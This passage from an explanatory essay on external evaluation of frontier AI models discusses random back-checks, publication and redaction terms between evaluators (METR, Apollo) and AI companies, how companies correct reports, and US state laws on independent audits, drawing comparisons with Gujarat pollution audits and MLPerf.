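A second team could check a random fifth of an evaluator's results each year. If an evaluator published 30 results and three were wrong, a random draw of six would include a wrong one only about half the time, so these checks would be a poor way to find every error. They would be more useful as a deterrent, since the evaluator would know that any result had a 20% chance of being checked. After several years, they would also give an estimate of the evaluator's error rate.

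The choice of back-checker also matters. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks weren't allowed to audit the kind of plants in the study, so they couldn't win customers by exposing or protecting an auditor. They used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, which was good for detecting lies but would not have exposed a flaw in the procedures. A back-check of an AI evaluation that used the same faulty answer key would likewise confirm a wrong score. At least some back-checks should use an independent key or a different grader.

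Confidentiality makes back-checks harder to organize. METR lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs, and its staff refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded there. These rules protect the companies' information, but they also prevent colleagues outside the team from noticing mistakes. Any back-checker would need its own agreement with the company.

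METR's rules also limit what its staff can say about AI developers from private knowledge. Staff may state specific facts that are already public but should avoid sweeping comparisons outside official communications. So if a METR employee doesn't criticize a company, the public can't infer that METR has seen nothing to criticize.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, already uses random audits. The benchmarks measure how quickly hardware and software can train or run AI models. Companies submit their results with code and logs, and the other participants can examine them and object before publication.

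The rules of MLPerf Inference, the part that covers running models, also provide for audits of up to two submissions per round. One is drawn at random, and the review committee can choose another. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company that made the submission. The company has to show that its result followed the rules, and the auditor sees its software, documents and machines under a confidentiality agreement.

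Competitors have the skill and a strong incentive to review each other's submissions. However, they gain from finding mistakes that made a rival look too fast and have little reason to report ones that made it look too slow, so their review may be one-sided. The random audit doesn't have this bias, but it covers few companies. If 25 companies entered a round and each was equally likely to be drawn, each would have a 4% chance of being audited, compared with 20% for a reading in Gujarat.

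MLPerf's peer review would be difficult to copy for dangerous-capability tests, because a company can't show its rivals a confidential model or instructions for a cyberattack. The random audit would be easier to copy, since it needs only one outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement.

### Publishing what the evaluator found

CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets can conflict with publishing useful reviews. The amount of computing power behind a model, for example, is valuable to a competitor but also relevant to how capable the next model might be.

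Anthropic is developing three tiers of publication rights for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may dispute these publicly. METR has publication rights similar to those of the middle tier, and more access.

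Requiring a company's approval to publish reviews can bias the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of the four. The public would see eight reviews, 25% of them unfavourable, when the true share was 40%. If evaluators could announce each review at the start and later say whether the company had blocked it, readers would at least know that some reviews were missing.

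Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles disclosure differently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

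This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a false rumour or an employee's misunderstanding, but it could also suppress a correct finding. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one employee had never answered the main survey question. If an Apollo researcher heard something similar in conversation and had no access to the survey forms, OpenAI could keep the detail out of the report by refusing to confirm it, and readers would learn only that a confirmation was missing.

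OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the confidentiality and publication terms of its work with outside testers. Publishing such terms lets readers judge how to interpret a tester's silence. This disclosure is easier to trust when it comes before the findings.

### Correcting the original report

A reviewer's right to criticize a company's report doesn't oblige the company to correct it. METR has a good practice for correcting its own documents. In May, it published both versions of its review with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see both the error and the effect of correcting it. METR also promised a further update if Anthropic made unexpected changes to its report that materially affected METR's opinion.

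In the Gujarat experiment, the back-checks didn't lead to the correction of individual reports. After the first year, the regulator received a summary of the auditors' accuracy that lacked the detail needed to penalize particular plants. The benefit was more honest reports and lower pollution afterwards. That may be enough for a plant that is audited every year, but it is less satisfactory when a company releases a powerful model based on one mistaken report.

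A company could commit to publishing a corrected figure next to the original within a set time of confirming an error, and to saying whether the correction changes any decision. This would be simple for a miscounted survey but harder for a dispute such as the one over "less than two" and "roughly two", where the company could claim that its statement was literally true. For disagreements of judgment, the company could link to the reviewer's conclusion from the original report so that readers can find it.

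### What the law requires

Bank examiners work for regulators, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't compel anyone to answer. METR cautioned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and said it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Its access has grown greatly since then, but it still has no legal authority over the companies.

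State laws in the US provide some of that authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frameworks and incident reports but no independent audit. Of the three states with such laws, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

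An audit of whether a company follows its own framework can miss errors in its evaluations. Suppose a framework requires extra security for any model that scores at least 65% on a test of hacking ability. A model's true score is 70%, but the grader fails a fifth of the correct attempts and passes a tenth of the wrong ones, so the company records 59% and releases the model without the extra security. A compliance auditor could confirm that the company ran the right test, recorded the result and applied its rule, but would find the error only by regrading a sample of the attempts.

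To catch errors of this kind, the Illinois auditors will need to examine transcripts and graders as well as procedures, and they will need some protection from the companies' power to choose and pay them. Gujarat's old system was also compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Most plants submitted their reports, but the auditors they had hired passed most of the readings that were over the legal limit.
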